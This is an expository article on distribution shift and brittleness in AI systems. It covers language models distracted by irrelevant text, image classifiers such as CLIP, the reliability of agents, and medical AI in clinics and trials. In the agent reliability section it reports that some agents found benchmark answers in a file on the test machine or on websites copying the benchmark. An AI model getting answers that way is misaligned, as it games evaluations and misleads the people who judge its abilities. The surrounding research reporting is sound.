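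The content of added text can matter more than its length. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 11 sets of tasks, including science questions, document search and customer service. It added an unrelated document, an unrelated conversation, or text that a language model had written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unweighted average across the 11 sets fell from 80.2% to 74.2% with the document, 67.3% with the conversation and 57.0% with the text resembling the question. On customer-service tasks for a shop, the unrelated conversation lowered Gemini's score from 74.8% to 40.0%.

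The largest drop the paper reports, 80%, is partly due to Lee and colleagues combining scores with a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. The figure is for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, whose score on one set of tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The plain average of its 11 scores fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 45%. The results with look-alike text may also not measure brittleness alone, because a model that follows a misleading document may be treating a bad source as reliable rather than failing to keep to the question.

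### Answers that change while the average stays the same

Adding unrelated text to a prompt can change many of a model's answers while leaving its average accuracy almost the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions. They ran each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different passages, to estimate how much of the change was due to chance.

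For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. The average of Δᵢ is the usual change in score. The average of |Δᵢ|, which Zhang and colleagues call instability, counts gains and losses alike. They also report the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Chance alone would make both instability and this loss greater than zero, so they estimated its contribution from the runs without added text and subtracted it. The table gives results in percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the models' reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

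| Model | Change in average score | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's average score hardly changed, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 16 points. Few users would send pages of made-up words, but random web pages and a history of 20 other exam questions also changed individual answers. The question history caused the most instability. Length also mattered, but even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect, and GPT-5.5's loss of accuracy on the worst-affected tenth stopped growing after about 100 tokens.

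An operator would find it hard to predict which questions are at risk. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions worst affected in one model overlapped with the worst-affected tenth in another only a little more than by chance, and ambiguous questions were no more affected than clear ones. The best clue was whether a model sometimes got a question right and sometimes wrong without any added text. Answers to such questions tended to change more, but the correlation was weak (0.21), and this inconsistency did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

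### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons step by step could notice a misspelling or disregard an irrelevant page. In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on both the original questions and those altered with typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces, but it reduced the average drop in accuracy only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when damage to the question does not also degrade the reasoning. GPT-5 graded Claude's written reasoning lower when the question contained errors and higher when the reasoning led to the right answer. The second result supports their suggestion only weakly, because GPT-5 had access to the correct answer while grading.

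Reasoning helped more against made-up words. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 almost as stable as GPT-5.5. But going from medium to high reasoning did not reduce either model's worst losses. High reasoning removed most of GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

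Lee and colleagues report the opposite. When distracting text was present, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning grew longer. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so the difficulty of the questions may explain both the length and the errors. The type of text may matter too, because a document that resembles the question can supply a false step, while made-up words give a model nothing to reason about. A developer whose system reads search results should therefore not assume that a higher reasoning setting will protect it.

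### A few points across millions of requests

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5 was the steadiest model that Zhang and colleagues tested, and its average score rose by 0.3 points when unrelated text was added. Its instability was 2.4 points, which combines gains of about 1.35 points and losses of about 1.05. If a service's requests behaved like these exam questions, the added text would cause roughly 10,500 new errors and 13,500 new correct answers per million requests. The operator would see a slight improvement in accuracy, but some users would get wrong answers that they would not have received otherwise. This is a particular concern if the system acts on an answer before anyone checks it.

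The errors may also fall mainly on certain users. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, and 5% of them contain enough stray spaces to lower accuracy on those requests by 6.5 points, as in Claude's worst case. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation, but the service gives 32,500 more wrong answers a day. If its accuracy is normally 78.6%, the same as Claude's exam accuracy, the error rate for the affected requests rises from 21% to 28%.

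Real requests also differ from exams because people write in dialects or second languages, leave out facts and ask follow-up questions. Studies of patients' conversations with language models test some of these differences more directly. A service can also run a paired test in reverse by correcting the spelling and spacing in a sample of real messages, without changing the content, and comparing the model's answers to the two versions separately for each group of users.

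## Whether larger models and broader training close the gap

Some weaknesses of older systems have shrunk without anyone targeting them. For example, the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet almost disappeared as image models grew and trained on more web data. Researchers study how general this pattern is by testing many models on the same two datasets, one ordinary and one shifted, and seeing how the two scores vary together.

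Comparing models that differ in size, design, training data and age all at once provides a different kind of evidence from a paired test. It can show that models with higher standard scores also tend to do better on shifted data, but not that enlarging a particular model would help, because the larger models may also have had better data.

### A second ImageNet

Developers had tuned models against the same ImageNet test photographs for a decade, and might have been fitting the models to those photographs rather than making them better at recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a second test set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNetV2. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving online workers the original labelling instructions.

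The models typically lost between 11 and 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the oldest neural network in the comparison, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could explain only about one point either way. If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. A straight line summarises the results well (in percent):

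new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models' scores almost exactly matched their original ones. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites a later experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets, so the extra difficulty seems to affect models much more than people.

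The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test, so the original ranking can still help someone choose between a very good classifier and a poor one. It is less useful for choosing among the top models, since those ranked first and fourth on the original test, with 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new one.

### Where the line holds and where it breaks

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted standard accuracy against shifted accuracy on a scale that stretches the two ends, so that going from 50% to 84% covers the same distance as going from 84% to 97.7%. The points often fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later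 years. A high R² means that one score predicts the other, but the drop between them can still be large.

The team also ran experiments that come closer to testing cause and effect. They trained models on small photographs in ten categories and varied the amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the set), the length of training, and settings such as model size, one at a time. Each change moved models along the line, so more data of the same kind raised accuracy on shifted data only by about as much as the rise in standard accuracy would predict.

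Nothing in the theory requires such a line, and in the example of the cows and camels the model with the higher standard score did worse in the new setting. Miller and colleagues found a real case almost as troubling. They tested models that detect tumours in images of breast tissue, first on images from familiar hospitals and then on images from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Much of this spread remained when they averaged each design over ten training runs, and also when they first trained the models on ImageNet.

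The linear fit was looser for wildlife cameras in new places than for satellite images. For the wildlife cameras, R² was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for the others. The line also fitted poorly when the researchers added random noise to pictures. Their mathematical analysis suggests one reason is that such noise changes how the data vary as well as how hard the pictures are. A hospital cannot easily tell in advance which pattern its images will follow.

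### Effective robustness

A model can improve on shifted data simply because it has become better at everything. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the standard score predicts:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

The prediction comes from the line fitted to ordinary models. If the line predicts 60% and the model scores 70%, the model's effective robustness is 10 percentage points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if its scores are high.

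Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which included some technique meant to make them robust. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on photographs without artificial alterations. Doing well on simulated noise, blur or fog was at most a weak sign of doing well on natural variation.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but the gains were small. One network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and another trained on about 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 had 2.1. A third, trained on 300 million pictures, was slightly below the line at −0.23, so quantity alone was not enough.

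### CLIP and the case for broad data

The results changed sharply the next year with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the closest match among short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on ImageNet's labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ResNet-101, a conventional classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

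| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, toys) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A (selected hard photographs) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts that a model scoring 76.2% on ImageNet will score 64.4% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores 5.7 points above the prediction. The two models differ far more on the other test sets.

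The ImageNet-A row is the most striking but the least informative. The dataset contains only photographs from the web that ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-101 is a close relative with many of the same weaknesses, so this selection lowers its score much more than CLIP's. Taori and colleagues had already observed the effect of this selection. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on ImageNet-A, and scores rose steeply for models even somewhat better than it.

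The comparison may also overstate CLIP's robustness. ResNet-101 was trained on photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet's test images, so it has an advantage on ImageNet that it loses on other datasets. CLIP was not trained this way and has no such advantage to lose. Part of its effective robustness may therefore come from an ImageNet score that is low for a model of its ability. This could account for a few points, but hardly for the 40-point difference on ObjectNet.

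CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the size of its training set, the variety of the images, the use of captions and the training method, and any of these could have caused the improvement. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations separately. In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures so that they could train on the same images with and without captions. They found that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

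Broad data did not help with everything. In Abbas and Deny's tests of objects in unusual poses, CLIP did worse than other networks with very large training sets. They point out that CLIP, unlike those networks, had no further training on ImageNet's categories. Their results also suggest that a network must be large enough to benefit from its data. Two versions of EfficientNet learned from the same 300 million images by the same method, but only the one with 480 million weights did unusually well, while the one with 66 million did about as well as networks with much less data. A family of networks trained on 3.6 billion images did not beat the larger EfficientNet.

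### Whether the tests were still unfamiliar

CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which probably include drawings, cartoons, cluttered kitchens and chairs photographed from above. If so, its scores on the shifted sets may measure how well it handles familiar material, and a high score would be little evidence of how it handles conditions that the web does not cover. *LAION-C* made this argument about ImageNet-C's simulated noise and blur.

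*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports retraining CLIP models without any image more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images are. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far ahead of ImageNet-trained models with similar scores on standard tests, so near copies of the test images cannot fully explain CLIP's advantage.

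But this procedure leaves many pictures of the same kind in the training data. If a test set contains a pencil drawing of a violin, the closest matches are removed but thousands of other pencil drawings stay. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted web images by style, trained CLIP models on natural photographs alone, and tested them on drawings and other renditions. The models did much worse than ordinary CLIP models, and the team concluded that training examples in the test's own style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance.

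The two experiments are consistent, because a model can benefit greatly from having seen drawings without having seen the particular drawing it is given. Its reliance on familiar styles hardly matters for a photo-search service, since most users' pictures will be in those styles. But it matters a great deal for a factory whose infrared camera produces images that rarely appear online.

### What augmentation and fine-tuning add

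Developers who cannot collect more varied pictures can use augmentation, which means training on altered copies of existing examples, such as rotated, cropped or recoloured photographs. In the tissue experiment, strong augmentation considerably narrowed but did not eliminate the spread of scores at the new hospital. Stains differ partly in colour, which software can imitate.

Augmentation helps less when software cannot easily produce the relevant change. The EfficientNet models that Abbas and Deny tested had trained on rotated pictures and recognised such pictures very well. They still had trouble when the object itself turned in three dimensions, because rotating a photograph of a bus does not show the underside of the bus.

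A model can gain effective robustness and still become less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained on images that a program had altered to mislead them. On a test that counts the worst of several neighbouring video frames, these networks scored an average of 6.7 points higher than their standard accuracy predicted. Yet the ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the same test than an ordinary ResNet-50. The training had lowered their standard accuracy so much that their predicted scores were very low. A deployer should therefore check how a repair changes accuracy on the shifted data, which Taori and colleagues call relative robustness.

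Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can make a model less robust. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's labelled photographs, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The adapted model had presumably learned details that help only on ImageNet. In Leinberger's rendered scenes, fine-tuning also increased reliance on backgrounds.

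Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found a simple way to keep most of both benefits in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They averaged the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the result moves towards the fine-tuned model. Compared with earlier fine-tuning methods, averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself, and the final model needs no more computation to run. However, the method requires access to both sets of weights, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. Averaging also cannot add knowledge that is missing from both models.

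### Reliability of language-model agents

Language models trained on broad data increasingly work as agents, which complete multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two benchmarks, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

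They divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome by similar steps and at similar cost. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. Robustness, the dimension closest to brittleness, is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, up to a maximum of 1

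The team calculated robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before it. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% therefore scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%. They tested three kinds of change: reworded instructions, different data formats and tool interfaces, and simulated faults such as a tool that fails to respond. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The team kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

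AI agents' accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while their reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across 15 agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Those two ranges are not directly comparable, because a weak agent can get a high reliability score. If an agent completes a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Four successes in five runs score 0.36, while five successes or five failures score 1. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* results. Because weak agents can already score this high, some of the slow growth in reliability comes from how the team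 measured it.

The scores for individual models show which dimension improved. The table combines three sets of τ-bench results: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
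| GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Most of GPT-5.5's lead in reliability over Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and smaller model, comes from predictability. Robustness contributed nothing because it was already near its maximum. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four in five tasks, but its accuracy did not fall when the tasks were reworded, so a high robustness ratio means little without high accuracy. GPT-5.2's lower ratio for rewording corresponds to a drop of 7.7 points, equivalent to two tasks out of 26.

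GAIA is the better test of rewording because it has more tasks and lets agents choose their own approach. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA had an accuracy of 68.5% and a rewording ratio of 0.77, which implies that it solved only about 53% of tasks when the instructions were reworded. The most accurate agent had a ratio of 0.88, which implies a drop of more than nine percentage points. The overall reliability scores do not show these losses.

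By contrast, paraphrases hardly affected most models on Brittlebench's exams. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents differ because a slightly different reading of a question can send an agent on a different web search, and each later step builds on that search. In τ-bench, the airline's tools allow few ways to go wrong. Some paraphrases may also have dropped a detail that a GAIA question needed, in which case the ratios overstate brittleness.

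Larger models tended to be more robust, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. The agents handled most simulated faults and format changes well, though the tests omitted many changes that occur in practice, such as a new version of a database.

The team had to correct two problems with its measurements. An earlier version of the consistency formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs counted the same as an even split. More seriously, some agents could find GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both before publishing the final results. When a model can browse, keeping test questions out of its training data is not enough to keep the test unfamiliar.

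Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a summary of the earlier version, consider how they might be wrong about the importance of reliability. If accuracy becomes high enough, unpredictable failures may be rare enough to tolerate, but the researchers estimate that unsupervised high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999%. They also concede that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, reliability would be perfect in about three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

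### Which gaps have shrunk

Gaps have shrunk most for the kinds of variation that are common on the web. Classifiers in 2019 struggled badly with household objects at odd angles, drawings, and common kinds of noise and blur, but the best recent models handle most of these well. The experiments on CLIP's training data make it likely that variety in the data caused much of this improvement, with size helping models to use it.

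Progress is slower where examples are scarce or the system has to act, as with robots whose cameras have moved. In RoboStressBench, the newest Qwen models scored higher than the older ones on both ordinary and difficult pictures, but their scores dropped more from the ordinary pictures to the difficult ones. Better models can therefore be safer in difficult scenes even as the gap between good and bad conditions widens.

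A supplier's claim that its model was trained on billions of images therefore matters most to a buyer whose images resemble what people post online. A buyer with a specialised camera or an unusual site can photograph the site after the model's training has ended, so that no copies are in the training set, then label the pictures and test the model on them.

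## Medical systems studied in clinics and with patients

Medical researchers test a new system in four broad stages, each usually more expensive than the last. A retrospective test runs the system on records that a hospital already holds. An external test does the same with records from a hospital that supplied no training data. In a prospective study, researchers install the system and follow new patients as they arrive. A randomised trial assigns patients or staff by chance to care with or without the system, then compares the results.

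A retrospective test on records from the training hospital is a standard test and has the same limits. An external test adds distribution shift but still leaves out the staff and patients who will use the system. A prospective study can include those people if they see the system's answers and act on them. Some prospective studies only run the system in the background, which can show that new images cause errors but not that nurses lose time dealing with the errors. A randomised trial adds a fair comparison with what would have happened without the system.

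Trials usually analyze people in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they ignored the tool. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 doctors gave six answers each, some with the offer of an AI assistant and some without. The main analysis grouped the answers by whether the assistant had been offered, and another grouped them by whether the doctor had used AI. The first comparison is closer to a hospital's decision, because a hospital can decide only whether to offer a tool. The second can mislead if doctors use the assistant mainly for cases they find hard.

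### Pneumonia X-rays from other hospitals

In a well-known case of shortcut learning, a pneumonia detector learned to recognise hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported it in an early external test, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, then tested them on new X-rays from the same places and on X-rays from Indiana.

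The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

| Training data | New X-rays from the training source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
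| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test, but much of that came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the same test. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either, so the combined test had made the network look better than it was and its drop in Indiana look larger.

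Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined test and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each Indiana score is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. The rise on the combined test is far too large to be chance, but the network showed no improvement in Indiana.

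A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of NIH's images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Covering the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture therefore would not have hidden which hospital an image came from.

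Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only by looking through the images. Ward patients had pneumonia more often, so even a model built for a single hospital could learn to use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

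A hospital's images also change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on X-rays that one institution collected up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on test images from that collection but 0.67 on a second collection that ran until January 2022 at the same institution. The two periods overlap, so time may not fully explain the drop.

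### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to an article in MIT Technology Review, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and an answer could take ten weeks. Google had an AI system that could in principle provide an answer in ten minutes.

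*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had already compared the network with human graders in a retrospective test on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics and interviewed them. Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs came out blurred or with dark areas. The designers had set the system to reject poor images rather than risk a wrong answer, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs.

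At first, patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images of eyes they believed were healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing the photographs. The system had to upload each image, so slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse described patients who had waited since six in the morning while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

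The earlier test contained only gradable images, so it could not have predicted any of this. For example, a hypothetical system that rejects 20% of images and is 95% accurate on the rest would give an immediate correct answer for only 76% of all images.

Changed inputs caused only part of the trouble. They included the dark photographs, which better lamps or more varied training images might have helped. Patients' journeys resulted from a rule about what to do with rejected images, and the researchers changed that rule during the study, which helped patients without requiring a better network. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel.

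Google and its Thai partners also measured accuracy in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened in clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the result supports using the system with that check rather than alone. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some for signs of disease and others for ungradable images or poor eyesight.

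Google continued the project despite these difficulties. It reports that the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings, and the company has begun licensing it to partners in India and Thailand.

### New scanners and new software in breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best current evidence. Programs that read mammograms typically score each one and flag those above a threshold. If a new scanner raises all the scores slightly, the program may still rank women correctly, and its AUC will not change, but it will flag more women who don't have cancer. A study that reports only AUC can miss this problem.

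*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a retrospective test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service screening services in Britain. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. Both detection rates are low, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared after the screening.

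The team next ran the system in the background at 12 sites, on 9,266 new cases. The new mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to reset the threshold. At the detection rate in the retrospective test, about 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women, these cases would include about 70 cancers. A study of that size can detect a shift in scores but is too small to measure the detection rate precisely. Because nobody acted on the system's output, the study also could not measure the effect on radiologists' decisions.

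Differences between mammography machines can affect an AI model's results even within one screening programme. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one model on images from three types of machine. Setting a separate threshold for each type cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even so, the model working alone would have sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' joint review as the existing system did, and it performed worse overall than two human readers with a joint review.

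A software update can also change the scores while the machines stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share barely changed (44.5% and 45.0%). To judge whether the update is an improvement, a clinic that sends every top-scoring mammogram to a second radiologist would also need to know how many healthy women now get the top score, since that number determines the radiologists' workload. The clinic can measure it by running both versions on its own recent mammograms.

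### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a program together with the radiologists who used it. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the program, Transpara version 1.7, scored each mammogram first. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas.

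According to the summary in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. False alarms did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93).

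ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. But the trial's data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the program if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. The result is good evidence that cutting the second reading for most women did not cause many cancers to be missed. It is not yet evidence that the program prevents interval cancers.

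The sensitivity figures are firmer. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with the program and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. With the program, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, and some may be harmless. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the position paper cites as a sign of real benefit.

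The trial's conditions help explain why it went well. A radiologist read every mammogram, so a woman whose score was wrongly low missed the second reading but still had her mammogram read once. The women came from an established screening programme, so their mammograms varied much less than the inputs a general-purpose system has to handle.

Another clinic could use the same kind of software differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the program's result, and the program could then send further cases to joint review. This protects against radiologists relying too much on the program, but it saves no reading time. MASAI's results do not apply to this arrangement, or to a program that reads mammograms without a radiologist.

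### Health chatbots and emergencies

Language models reach patients with fewer such safeguards. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions written by doctors, each in 16 versions. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

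In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot chose a less urgent level than the doctors had. These 64 responses cover only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other classic emergencies, the chatbot made no such error. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would miss emergencies in general.

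The different versions of each case allow paired comparisons. In some versions, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In cases on the border between two levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Of the 32 shifted answers, 30 were still within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The patient's race and sex made no significant difference, but the data are too sparse to rule out a sizeable one.

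A more serious case of brittleness involved a banner that directs people to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the versions that added normal laboratory results. Those results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so the banner should still have appeared. In five further scenarios, the banner also appeared for some descriptions and not others, in a pattern that didn't match the level of danger.

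### How the answer format changes the error rate

Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to answer with a single letter and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. They used either the original wording or a version with the same facts in a patient's style, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written reply. Two language models then converted each written reply to one of the four levels.

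| Wording and answer | Correct level, all cases (%) | Emergencies rated too low (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original, written reply | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's style, letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's style, written reply | 78.7 | 50.0 |

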